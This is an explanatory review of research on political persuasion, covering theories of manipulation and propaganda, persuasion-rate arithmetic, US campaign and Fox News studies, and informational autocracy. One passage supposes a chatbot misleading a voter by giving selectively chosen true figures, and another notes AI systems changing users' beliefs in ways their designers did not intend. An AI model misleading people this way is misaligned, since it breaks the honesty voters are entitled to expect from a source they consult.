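# Political persuasion by media and language models, and whether populations can resist propaganda

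## What persuasion, manipulation and propaganda are, and how their effects are measured

Political persuasion is the effort to change what people believe, prefer or do in public life through communication. Candidates persuade through speeches and advertisements, media owners through the choice and slant of news, and governments through schools, broadcasters and official statements. Language models, the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now produce political arguments for anyone who asks. Philosophers have mostly studied what separates fair from unfair persuasion, while economists, political scientists and psychologists have tried to measure how well persuasion works. Both kinds of work bear on the old question of whether those in power can govern a population through propaganda.

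Persuasion is the broadest term and covers both good and bad reasons. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, an economists' review of the evidence, limit the term to messages, which excludes bribes and force. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Propaganda is organised, one-sided communication meant to serve those who hold or seek power. The terms overlap. Propaganda may manipulate its audience, and it may also consist entirely of true statements.

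### From fair argument to deception

Suppose a government seeks re-election after unemployment has fallen from 8 to 6 percent during its term. It argues fairly if it gives both figures, explains how its hiring subsidy probably helped, and admits that unemployment also fell in neighbouring countries. In *Telling Propaganda from Legitimate Political Persuasion*, Godber and Origgi (2023) hold that rational persuaders may argue one side and leave out much of the evidence, as long as they convey the facts fairly and without misleading hints. On their view, a vaccination campaign can leave out the extremely low risk of a blood clot if its arguments reflect the balance of the evidence.

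Now the party makes a film in which a father puts on his work clothes, his daughter waves, music swells, and the two figures appear. Music is not a reason to vote for anyone, but Godber and Origgi accept emotional appeals that accompany reasons and help viewers pay attention to them.

The party then cuts the line about the neighbours from the film. More importantly, it leaves out its own economists' report that most of the fall came from people who gave up looking for work and so were no longer counted. The film still includes the 8 and the 6, which are both accurate.

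A harsher version of the advertisement makes no argument. It shows a closed factory and a crying child while a voice warns that the opposition will take your job, a claim for which the party has no evidence. This resembles the "Daisy" advertisement of 1964, in which Lyndon Johnson's campaign showed a small child counting flower petals just before a nuclear explosion and hinted that Barry Goldwater would start a nuclear war. Finally, the party engages in deception when it invents a rate of 3 percent and pays people to pose as ordinary workers and praise it online.

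The film with the two accurate figures is the hard case, because a fact-checker would pass every sentence in it. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this technique "rational manipulation". The speaker argues for a conclusion she sincerely believes, but deliberately withholds a true fact because her listener might well count it against that conclusion. The listener has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold it. Breakey thinks this wrongs the listener, who presumably wants to decide on all the evidence he would find relevant. It also fails a "sunlight test", because it stops working once the speaker admits to it.

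The audience's expectations matter a good deal here. Voters know that a campaign film presents the campaign's side, and Breakey allows politicians and salespeople to offer only supporting evidence, though not to lie. The same two figures would be misleading if they came from a national statistics office, or from a chatbot that a voter takes for a reference work, because the audience would have good reason to expect the whole picture. A speaker who has time for only her strongest points has an excuse for omitting the rest, but that excuse weakens in long or repeated communication. A ruling party with years of daily airtime can hardly claim that it lacked time.

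Selective truth is also common in politics. Bilotta, Binetti and Manferdini (2026), in *Blameocracy*, analysed 4.2 million tweets by members of the US Congress and used an AI-assisted procedure to check claims that tied a political action to an economic result. About 10 percent of these claims held up as stated, roughly 90 percent needed a qualification that the tweet did not include, and outright unsupported claims were rare. Much of this is not manipulation in Breakey's sense, since tweets are short and a politician may not know the missing qualification. A ban on false statements would still allow most of these claims.

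Philosophers have no agreed test for sorting such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes three main approaches. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, which fits hidden influence well but not nagging or guilt trips, because their targets usually notice them. The second defines it as trickery that induces false beliefs or inappropriate emotions, which also leaves out nagging. The third defines it as pressure short of coercion, which includes nagging but leaves out deception without pressure. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses a more practical test by the political theorist Keith Dowding, which requires speakers to appeal only to reasons and emotions that move them too. A politician fails this test if he privately worries about how immigrants will vote but talks to the public about immigrant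 crime. Noggle objects that dozens of people may make one advertisement, and it is unclear whose beliefs should count.

Language models strengthen that objection. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. They leave out intent because a system may persuade people of things its designers never had in mind. Researchers can at least measure whether beliefs changed without determining who intended the change.

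### What governing through propaganda would mean

According to Jowett and O'Donnell's *Propaganda & Persuasion* (2015), the word propaganda comes from a congregation the Vatican founded in 1622 to propagate the faith, and it lost its neutrality because of the Church's opposition to Protestantism. They define propaganda by its purpose, as a deliberate and systematic attempt to get the response the propagandist wants. Quaranto and Stanley, in *Propaganda*, belong to a tradition that defines it by a defect, which is that it bypasses reason, often while looking reasonable. They cite an 1896 book by Frederick Hoffmann, full of statistics, that blamed race for high mortality among Black Americans. Hoffmann dismissed bad living conditions as a cause, yet accepted them as the cause of similar problems among white immigrants. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* (2024) also rejects the idea that political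 propaganda can be neutral or good.

*Against Irrationalism in the Theory of Propaganda* (Hyska, 2023) gives a strong counterexample to the view that propaganda must work through faulty reasoning. Official Syrian discourse under Hafiz al-Asad called the president the country's "premier pharmacist", which, according to the political scientist Lisa Wedeen, nobody believed. A Syrian who concluded that a state able to fill the media with absurdities could also crush dissent was reasoning well. Scholars use the term hard propaganda for crude praise or threats that display power, and soft propaganda for messages meant to be believed. Since both can help a ruler, it makes more sense to define propaganda by whom it serves than by an error in the listener's reasoning.

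Governing through propaganda would then mean staying in power because communication produces belief, resignation or fear that citizens would not otherwise have. Believers think the government is competent. Resigned citizens have decided that everyone lies, or that nothing will change. Quaranto and Stanley cite the Russian broadcaster RT, whose motto is "Question More", as an example of propaganda that aims to create doubt without persuading people of anything in particular. Fearful citizens have learned, as Syrians did from the claim that Asad was the country's leading pharmacist, that the government can make people repeat things they don't believe.

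A government meets this standard only if its propaganda makes it more popular and its survival depends on that popularity, rather than on the police or rising wages. Most research on persuasion tests only whether messages change minds. Showing that those changes help a government survive requires separate evidence from elections, protests and repression.

### From all-powerful propaganda to minimal effects

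Early writers rarely questioned whether propaganda worked, because they had seen the growth of mass advertising and the great propaganda campaigns of the early twentieth century. In 1922 the American journalist Walter Lippmann described citizens who must hold opinions on matters far outside their experience and are therefore largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders. In 1928 Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, defended propaganda, arguing that even distorted messages often inform people.

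Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues then tracked individual voters through presidential campaigns, in books published in 1944 and 1954. After months of intense campaigning, most respondents held their original views more firmly. Few had changed party, and those who had changed had, if anything, seen less of the campaign. Joseph Klapper concluded in 1960 that mass communication reinforces opinions more often than it changes them, and this view, known as "minimal effects", was the consensus for decades. One weakness of this evidence is that respondents chose how closely to follow the campaign, and people who follow politics closely tend to have already made up their minds.

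The political scientist John Zaller's 1992 model helps to explain the pattern. Larreguy and Marshall (2019) describe it in *The Incentives and Effects of Independent and Government-Controlled Media*. A person must first receive a message, which means encountering it and taking it in. Whether they then accept it depends on the argument and on signs of the source's credibility. When later asked for an opinion, they draw on a sample of the considerations they have accepted, from which old and unrepeated messages have dropped out. People who ignore politics rarely receive the message, while well-informed people with strong views receive it, recognise its source and reject it, so the most persuadable people are those in between.

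Suppose a message reaches 20 percent of the least attentive voters and half of those accept it, so it persuades 10 percent of the group. If it reaches 50 percent of the moderately attentive and 40 percent of those accept it, it persuades 20 percent. If it reaches 90 percent of the most attentive but only 10 percent of those accept it, it persuades 9 percent. Controlling the media helps a ruler reach more people, but it doesn't ensure that they accept the message.

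A rival to Zaller's theory holds that voters update their beliefs rationally, weighing each report by its source's incentives. Larreguy and Marshall find the two theories' predictions hard to tell apart, because both imply that the best-informed voters change their views least. The predictions may differ for outlets with a known bias, whose reports rational voters would discount but Zaller's voters may fail to filter out.

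### Experiments and units

To separate a message's effect from its audience's habits, researchers need groups whose exposure (whether and how often the message reaches them) differs for reasons unrelated to their opinions. In a survey experiment, they randomly assign some paid participants to see a message or hold a conversation, and compare them with participants who do not. Random assignment isolates the effect, but participants attend to something they might have skipped at home, and they usually report opinions instead of casting votes.

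A field experiment uses random assignment in the setting where the behaviour normally occurs. In a Texas governor's race, Alan Gerber and colleagues persuaded a campaign to start its television and radio advertising early in some randomly chosen markets and late in others, while a daily survey tracked voters' attitudes. Jeffrey Conroy-Krutz and Devra Moehler varied the partisan talk radio played on commuter buses in Ghana.

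Governments seldom let researchers randomise their broadcasts, so much of the evidence on mass media comes from natural experiments, in which chance factors such as terrain or signal strength determine who can tune in. Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues compared votes at Russian polling stations in 1999 according to the area's likely reception of NTV, then the only national channel independent of the government. They found that Vladimir Putin's Unity party did worse where reception was good. Larreguy and Marshall note that this design usually measures access rather than viewing, so it tends to understate the effect on people who watch, and that it tests a channel's whole output, so it cannot isolate the effect of a single report.

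Studies report effects in different units. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, canvassers who knocked on doors raised turnout by 2.4 percentage points, from 44.8 to 47.2 percent. On a 0–100 opinion scale, a 2.4-point effect means that the average answer moved by that much, which could reflect small shifts by many people or large shifts by a few. To compare results across scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers are spread. If the SD on a 100-point scale is 25 points, a 5-point shift equals 0.2 SD.

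Sometimes the standard deviation (SD) measures the size of the treatment rather than its effect. Bilotta and colleagues found that a one-SD rise in the monthly share of a politician's tweets that assign blame increased small-donation revenue by about 2.6 percent in a county with average Twitter use. In separate survey data, support for a politician rose by 1 percentage point in the week after days when all of the politician's tweets assigned blame, and the gain faded within two weeks.

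### The persuasion rate

A raw difference of two points could come from a feeble message that everyone saw or a potent one that hardly anyone saw. The persuasion rate, which Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced in a 2007 study of Fox News, corrects for this:

f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

T is the treatment group, at which the message is aimed, and C is the control group. The shares of each group that do what the message urges are yT and yC. The shares that the message reaches are eT and eC. The share that would act with no message is y0. The result, f, is the share persuaded among people whom the message reached and who would not have acted without it.

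Suppose a partisan channel reaches 40 percentage points more of the voters in one group of towns than in another, its favoured party wins 2 points more of the vote there, and half the voters would have chosen that party regardless. The persuasion rate is then f = 0.02 / 0.40 × 1 / 0.5 = 10 percent. Among 1,000 voters, the channel reaches an extra 400. Of these, 200 already supported the party, and the 20 additional votes come from the other 200. The New Haven canvassers reached only 27 percent of the households they were assigned, so their 2.4-point effect corresponds to a persuasion rate of about 16 percent.

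DellaVigna and Gentzkow's formula assumes random exposure and the same persuasion rate for everyone, and they substitute yC when y0 is unknown. Sung Jae Jun and Sokbae Lee showed in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* that the commonly used measure often overstates the true causal rate. The result is also harder to interpret when a message pushes some people the other way, as Serbian nationalist radio did when it reached Croatia and increased the vote for extreme Croatian nationalists.

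Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, explain that the persuasion rate helps distinguish two reasons for a small average effect. There may have been few people left to persuade, in which case the persuader needs a better-chosen audience, or the message may have failed with those people, in which case the persuader needs a better message. The usual rate leaves out people who would have acted anyway. Jun and Lee also define a backward rate: among people who acted after exposure, the share who would not have acted without it. In the example above, 220 of the 400 extra people reached vote for the party, 20 of them because of the channel, so the backward rate is 9 percent.

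A message with a high persuasion rate can still have a trivial effect on an election. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailer that reaches 10 percent of its target group and raises the group's turnout by 1 percentage point, when 80 percent of recipients would vote anyway. Its persuasion rate is 50 percent because it persuades half of the recipients who would otherwise stay at home, but those recipients make up only 2 percent of the target group. A government that dominates the national media can have a larger effect with a less persuasive message. If half the electorate opposed the government and its message reached 90 percent of voters, a persuasion rate of 10 percent would gain it 4.5 percentage points of the vote.

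## How much campaigns and partisan media change votes

The best evidence on how much campaigns and partisan news change votes comes from the United States, where campaigns have let researchers randomise some of their messages and the uneven spread of cable television created natural experiments. This evidence shows what human persuaders can achieve when their opponents are free to answer, so it provides a baseline for judging state propaganda and chatbots.

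### Knocking on doors

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies. Most of the earlier experiments tested mail, phone calls or canvassing, and a few tested television or online advertising. Kalla and Broockman's best guess from the earlier experiments was that campaign contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about 1 voter in 800. The most optimistic figure they thought the evidence could support was 1 in 175.

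Few of those experiments had precisely measured the effects of face-to-face conversation, so Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, an organisation that canvasses door to door, during elections in 2015 and 2016. The organisation first invited voters by post to take an online survey, which had dozens of questions on many subjects so that voters would not connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then knocked and waited until the right person came to the door before delivering either a political message or a placebo. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups using only people who had answered the door. In the political version, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then described the candidates' records on it. Follow-up surveys asked about the candidates.

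Pooling the new and old studies of personal contact near a general election gave an average effect on vote choice of 0.58 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66. The data are consistent with no effect, but also with an effect of 1.5 points, which would be useful to a campaign that could talk to every voter.

Poor canvassing doesn't explain the result, because the same organisation did much better in other settings. Its visits six weeks before Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, visits that began in late August raised support for the Democrat by about 6 points at first. That gain had disappeared when researchers resurveyed the same voters near election day, and the programme had no measurable effect on the race in the final weeks. The gain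 in the Texas advertising experiment by Gerber and colleagues was also short-lived, starting at about 5 points and fading within a week.

The exceptions close to election day took unusual effort. In Oregon in 2008, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters to find those who agreed with it, then mailed only those voters about the Republican senator's record. Many had not realised that he did not consistently share their view, and the mail moved their votes by about 4 points. Kalla and Broockman doubt that many campaigns could copy this, since most voters don't answer surveys and few candidates are so out of step with their state on an issue that voters care about and easily understand.

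### Testing advertisements

Field experiments can easily cover only a fraction of campaigns' television spending, so researchers have turned to survey experiments. For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran one in each of 29 weeks between March and November 2016. Participants watched current presidential advertisements or, in the control group, a car insurance advertisement, and then answered a short survey. Across 49 political advertisements, 59 experimental comparisons and 34,000 people, the average advertisement shifted a candidate's favourability by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote intention by 0.7 percentage points. The effect on vote intention was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

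Coppock and colleagues found little sign that small average effects hide large effects on the right audience, a common explanation for small averages. They kept the design constant from week to week to test this. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and candidates' advertisements about as well as those from outside groups. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to similar degrees, as did people inside and outside the battleground states.

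Repeating the experiment also showed that a single trial can easily mislead. The largest weekly gain in favourability was 0.43 points, according to the *Errata* to the study, or nearly nine times the average. In another week the estimate was almost half a point in the wrong direction. Chance produces about this much variation in samples of one or two thousand people, but a researcher who had run only the best week might have taken the result as real and published an explanation for it.

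Campaigns now run such tests themselves and usually keep the results private. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses an archive of every candidate-persuasion test that one company, Swayable, ran for Democratic and left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020. The archive contains 146 experiments on 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns, with about half a million respondents. Because the archive is complete, campaigns and academic journals could not filter out the failures.

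Respondents watched either a campaign advertisement or a public-service video, such as one about smoking, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The average advertisement moved this rating by 2.3 points in 2018 races for Congress and other offices below the presidency. In 2020, the effect was 1.2 points in similar races and 0.8 points in the presidential race. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects on people watching at home.

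Some advertisements were clearly more persuasive than others. The standard deviation of their true effects was about half the size of the average effect, so it was common for an advertisement to be 50 percent more or less persuasive than the average. Almost nothing about an advertisement's content reliably predicted how persuasive it was. Research assistants coded whether each one was positive or negative, who delivered the message, which emotions it appealed to and whether it offered new facts. Features associated with success in 2018 often failed to predict it in 2020. Campaigns can therefore find a better advertisement by testing several, but they can't rely on general rules for making one.

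### Why late messages fail

Kalla and Broockman argue that by the last weeks of a general election most voters already have what they need to choose. The ballot lists each candidate's party, and most voters now agree with their own party on the issues where they have an opinion. They have also heard arguments from both sides through news coverage and the rival campaigns. Another message either repeats something they have heard or draws attention to something that matters less to them than the candidate's party.

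Party labels can't settle the choice in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party, or on a ballot measure, where citizens vote directly on a proposal with no party label. Campaign contact had clear effects on average in both kinds of election, including competitive ones where voters heard from several sides. One of Kalla and Broockman's North Carolina experiments gives similar evidence from races held on the same day. Canvassers argued in person about the presidential and Senate races and had no measurable effect on either. They also left leaflets about a nonpartisan state Supreme Court race, and these appeared to raise support for the endorsed candidate by roughly 9 points. That estimate is imprecise, and some voters may have had the leaflet in front of them when they answered the survey.

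Inattention also limits persuasion, as Zaller's model predicts, but it can't explain the canvassing results, because those voters had talked with someone about the election at their doors and still did not change their votes.

The evidence that campaigns persuade more voters in primaries than in general elections is weaker than the evidence that early effects fade. Coppock and colleagues found that general-election advertisements moved favourability by about 0.12 points more than primary advertisements, the opposite of what the party-label argument would suggest, although the difference was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that voters already knew Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton well during the 2016 primaries. Hewitt and colleagues found larger effects below the presidential level, which also suggests that familiarity matters, since people have more to learn about a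 candidate for Congress than about a sitting president.

### The spread of Fox News

A loyal viewer may watch a partisan channel for hours every week for years, which is far more exposure than a 30-second advertisement provides. The effect of that viewing is hard to measure because many people who choose Fox News would vote Republican anyway.

DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, used the haphazard way Fox News reached American homes. After Rupert Murdoch launched the channel in October 1996, it had to persuade each cable company to carry it, often in place of another channel, and companies signed at different times. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband offered Fox in 32.5 percent of the towns its affiliates served in the sample, while Adelphia, which signed later, offered it in 7.5 percent. Neighbouring towns with similar politics could therefore differ in whether they had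 the channel.

DellaVigna and Kaplan compared the change in the Republican presidential vote between 1996 and 2000 across 9,256 towns. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns where Fox News had arrived. To check whether the channel had simply gone to towns that were already moving right, they looked for the same difference in 1988–1992 and 1992–1996, before it existed, and found none. The Republican share of the Senate vote also rose by about 0.7 points, even though Fox gave most of those races little coverage. This suggests that the channel changed viewers' general political outlook as well as their opinion of George W. Bush.

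DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated the national effect at about 200,000 votes, in an election that Bush won by carrying Florida by 537 votes. Their persuasion rate depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. If it includes everyone who remembered watching Fox in the past week, the channel persuaded 3 to 8 percent of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. If it includes only people whose diaries recorded at least half an hour of viewing, the rate rises to between 11 and 28 percent, because the same votes come from a much smaller audience.

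In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used better records and found that nearly 40 percent of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had classed as lacking Fox in 2000 did have it. With the corrected records, the estimated gain fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points, little more than half its original size.

Once nearly every cable system carried Fox, researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it, so Martin and Yurukoglu compared towns where it had different channel numbers. People flicking through channels watch more of those with low numbers, and Fox's number in each town depended largely on when the local cable system had added it. They found that Fox did not have lower numbers in places that had voted more Republican in 1996. Satellite subscribers in the same areas, who all saw a single national channel list, did not watch more Fox where its cable number was low,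 so local taste for the channel can't explain the extra cable viewing.

A typical difference in channel position (one standard deviation) added about 2.5 minutes of Fox viewing a week, which raised the Republican presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points among people who watched more because of the channel's position. The same estimate for MSNBC, a rival that moved to the left around 2006, was close to zero and imprecise.

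Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which people choose channels that suit their politics and what they watch gradually changes those politics. According to this model, removing Fox from cable would have cut the Republican presidential vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008, as its audience grew and its coverage moved further right. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effects in later years were larger than the two had expected. The figures for 2004 and 2008 deserve more caution than the 0.3-point estimate, because they extrapolate from small differences in viewing to a country with no Fox News.

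A longer study, covering 2000 to 2020, supports the direction of these estimates. *From viewers to voters*, by Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2024), found that Fox had moved Americans' ideology and party identity to the right, and that this shift had helped Republican candidates at every level of government over the past decade. According to PsyPost, the study left open whether the channel mainly influences people who already lean Republican.

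### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

Natural experiments show that a channel changes votes but reveal little about what its viewers learn. In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox viewers to watch CNN for a month, and published the results as *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025). According to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2022), they recruited about 800 registered voters who reported watching an average of 14 hours of Fox a week. Of these voters, 92 percent called themselves Republicans. The researchers randomly assigned more than 300 of them to receive $15 an hour for watching CNN instead, and quizzed them regularly on its coverage. This group watched nearly six hours of CNN a week.

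CNN gave much more time to the severity of the pandemic, while Fox played it down and consistently implied that Joe Biden supported defunding the police. Yale Alumni Magazine reported that the people who had switched to CNN were 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, 6 points less likely to believe that Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They also became more negative about Trump and more aware of bias on Fox.

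The participants were committed partisans in the last months of a presidential campaign, who should be the least likely to change their views according to theories of fixed loyalty. They accepted information from a channel they had avoided, probably because much of it was new to them, but they did not change their party identification. Most went back to Fox when the payments stopped, and many of the effects seem to have faded, though Kalla called the later data inconclusive.

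A month of CNN is a small counterweight to years of Fox, and few Fox viewers would watch it without being paid. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media have real power "in part because its consumers don't want to watch alternatives". Weak partisans, independents and supporters of the other party together make up more than half of the audience for partisan channels. In *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption* (2025), Broockman and Kalla argue that people can form a habit of watching a partisan channel for reasons unrelated to politics, even when they don't fully share its slant.

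### Small effects and political power

Campaigns and media owners can have considerable power even when average effects are small, because many American elections are close and advertisers reach millions of people. Hewitt and colleagues use an earlier estimate that television advertising costs about $200 for each net vote gained. At that price, a Senate campaign that spent $5 million would gain 25,000 votes. If it tested several advertisements and found one 50 percent better than average, the same money would gain 37,500. This assumes that differences measured in surveys carry over proportionally to real broadcasts, which nobody has established. In Hewitt and colleagues' simulations, it pays for a campaign to spend 10 to 13 percent of its media budget on testing. The richest campaigns gain most from a better advertisement because they can afford to show it most often.

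Media owners can also influence which candidates and issues voters can choose between. *Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements* (Li and Martin, 2025) studied the Tea Party, a conservative movement that challenged the Republican leadership from 2009. Fox gave Tea Party candidates airtime earlier than CNN and MSNBC did, and for most of 2009 and 2010 their share of the words spoken on Fox was more than double their share on MSNBC. On cable news, these candidates talked more about subjects such as immigration enforcement, while other Republicans talked more about taxes, unemployment and healthcare.

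Li and Martin used Fox News's channel position to separate the channel's effect from the tastes of its viewers. Greater exposure to Fox did not noticeably increase attendance at Tea Party rallies in April 2009. Later in that election cycle, it raised donations to Tea Party candidates and their share of the vote in Republican primaries, but it did not change donations to other Republicans. The effects came mainly from people who already gave to Republicans or voted for them. A study of the general-election vote could miss these effects, because a loyal Republican who switches from a mainstream candidate to a Tea Party one still votes Republican in November. The change appears in the party's positions and in whom it sends to Congress.

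Experiments also miss the effect of earlier exposure when everyone has already received the message. Suppose a year of hostile coverage has lowered a president's support by 5 points among all voters. A researcher who shows half of a sample one more hostile report might measure an effect of 0.1 points, because support in the control group has already fallen by the same 5 points. Kalla and Broockman, and Coppock and colleagues, all acknowledge that they measured the effect of one more contact or advertisement, not of a whole campaign. Comparisons between towns with and without Fox have a similar limit. If Fox changed what Republican politicians said or what other channels covered, those changes also reached voters in towns without Fox, and the comparison would miss their effect.

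The experiments cannot measure the size of these hidden effects, which could be small. The Fox studies do show that persuasion grows when exposure is long and one-sided, and that competition weakens it. DellaVigna and Kaplan found a smaller effect in towns whose cable systems offered more channels. Many governments, unlike American broadcasters, can take their rivals off the air.

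## How state propaganda changes what people believe

Governments that take their rivals off the air can reach almost every voter, but this gains them little if citizens, who usually know that the state broadcaster serves the government, ignore what it reports. Economists have explained why even careful reasoners may be persuaded by a source they know is biased. Researchers have used changes in broadcasting and schooling in Germany, Russia, Ukraine and China to study how much people are persuaded in practice.

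### Why citizens may follow a biased source

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) opens with the example of a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full outcome. The judge knows all this and is Bayesian, meaning that she updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. Even so, the prosecutor can design his investigations so that she convicts 60 percent of defendants, twice as many as are guilty.

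The same arithmetic works for a government and its broadcaster. Suppose citizens see a 30 percent chance that their government is competent, and will support it if that chance reaches 50 percent. State media always report success when the government is competent. When it is incompetent, they report success with probability q and admit failure the rest of the time. Citizens know q. After a success report, the probability that the government is competent is

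0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

The numerator is the chance that the government is competent and state media report success, and the denominator is the total chance that they report success. The fraction equals 50 percent when q is 3/7. At that value, state media report success 60 percent of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7), and citizens support the government after every such report.

The table applies four reporting rules to 100 governments, of which 30 are competent.

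| Rule when the government is incompetent | Success reports | Belief in competence after a success report | Governments that win support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never report success (honest media) | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Report success 3/7 of the time | 60 | 50% | 60 |
| Report success 5/7 of the time | 80 | 37.5% | 0 |
| Always report success | 100 | 30% | 0 |

When media are honest, a success report makes citizens certain that the government is competent, although a 50 percent belief would be enough to win their support. Under the 3/7 rule, media also report success for 30 of the 70 incompetent governments, which lowers belief after a success report to 50 percent. If media lied more often than that, belief would fall below 50 percent and a success report would no longer win support for any government. If they always reported success, belief would stay at 30 percent, where it was before the report.

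Propaganda of this sort can't raise the average belief of rational citizens. Their belief in the government is 50 percent after a success report and zero after an admission of failure, which still averages 30 percent across all reports. The government gains because citizens at 30 percent were already withholding their support, so it loses none when their belief drops to zero. Citizens gain nothing from watching. With no media, they would oppose all 100 governments and be right about 70. Under the 3/7 rule, they wrongly support 30 and are again right about 70.

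This result depends on state media following the reporting rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the persuader cannot distort or conceal information once it is known, but a government in trouble has strong reasons to do both. If viewers suspected that the broadcaster would report success whatever happened, its reports would no longer change their beliefs. Something would have to make the broadcaster keep admitting failures, such as editors with some independence or a reputation it was afraid to lose.

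The gain also depends on what citizens thought beforehand. If they think there is a 10 percent chance that the government is competent, state media can falsely report success in only one-ninth of the cases where it is incompetent, and the government wins support 20 percent of the time. An unpopular government must therefore admit failure often to be believed when it reports success. If citizens start at 60 percent, they support the government without hearing anything. Admitting failure could only do harm, so the government does best to broadcast nothing that might change their minds.

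### Ruling by appearing competent

Guriev and Treisman (2015), in *How Modern Dictators Survive*, used similar reasoning to explain how a dictator could stay in power with little violence. Scholars now call such a regime an informational autocracy. In the theory, citizens can't directly see whether their ruler is competent. They infer it from their own living standards, from state propaganda, and from what an informed elite, who can see the ruler's failings, tells them through independent media. If the rest of the public also concludes that he is incompetent, it overthrows him.

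The ruler can pay for convincing propaganda, censor the independent media, buy off the elite or equip the police to put down an uprising. All of these take money that would otherwise raise living standards, and citizens have more reason to doubt him when they are poorer. Censorship and bribery both keep the elite quiet, so a ruler who relies on one needs less of the other. Both also make propaganda more useful, because nobody contradicts it. An incompetent ruler can survive this way as long as economic shocks are not too large, and his reputation may even improve while living standards fall.

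Alberto Fujimori's government in Peru made some of these choices. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) describes how his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, paid television stations million-dollar bribes to skew their coverage. When an aide proposed death threats against one television magnate, Montesinos refused to be "so clumsy". Instead, he had the man stripped of his Peruvian citizenship, so that rules against foreign ownership of media would cost him his station. Open violence would have damaged the image of competent government that the bribes were meant to protect.

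Guriev and Treisman tested whether dictators in general had moved this way, using records on leaders who took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. Among those who took office in the 1980s, 62 percent had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 percent of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 percent for the 1970s group to 16 percent for the 2000s group. The fall in killings is steeper among rulers who faced no civil war, so a decline in civil wars does not explain it. Better reporting of abuses does not explain these declines either, since it should have made recent dictators look worse.

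These numbers fit the theory but don't show that propaganda replaced violence. Guriev and Treisman list other likely causes, including the human rights movement and the declining appeal of authoritarian ideologies after the Cold War. Their evidence from the Gallup World Poll bears more directly on the mechanism. In democracies, highly educated people were more likely than others to approve of their government, while in authoritarian states they tended to be more critical of it and more aware of censorship. This gap should appear if rulers fool the public but not the elite, but it could also appear if educated people care more about political freedom.

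*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) also predicts when such regimes begin and end. Manipulation replaces open violence once the informed elite is large enough, and democracy replaces manipulation once the elite is too large to bribe or censor. Regimes can also return to violence. Guriev and Treisman thought this might have happened in Turkey after the 2016 coup attempt, when the government detained tens of thousands of people.

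Rulers may not have to choose between propaganda and repression. Talgatova's review of the field, *Information Control in Autocracies* (2026), contrasts Guriev and Treisman's view of propaganda as an alternative to repression with a 2025 model by Gitmez, Molavi and Sonin, in which the two often increase together. Kamenica and Gentzkow's arithmetic suggests one reason. To win over sceptics whose belief starts at 10 percent, state media can lie in only one-ninth of bad cases. If the police silence those sceptics, the media need to convince only people who start at 30 percent, and can lie almost four times as often.

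Evidence from democracies helps explain why rulers censor. In Brazil, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared mayors whose randomly scheduled audits came out before an election with mayors whose audits came out after it. According to Larreguy and Marshall, mayors whose audits revealed more than one corruption violation lost 10 percentage points of the vote, mostly in municipalities with a local radio station that could spread the news. Voters seem to have expected one violation and punished only mayors who had more, so where people already think badly of their rulers, a scandal has to be large to change their minds.

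### Telling supporters what they already believe

In Guriev and Treisman's account, citizens support a bad ruler because they draw the wrong conclusion from limited information. Shirikov (2022), in *How Propaganda Works*, doubts that this describes Russia, where many people know that state television is biased and trust it anyway. He argues that when a ruler has a large base and the opposition is politically far from it, the most effective propaganda repeats what supporters already think. Viewers hear that their country is admirable and their grievances are justified, and they conclude that the channel is on their side. The government can later use that trust to explain away bad news.

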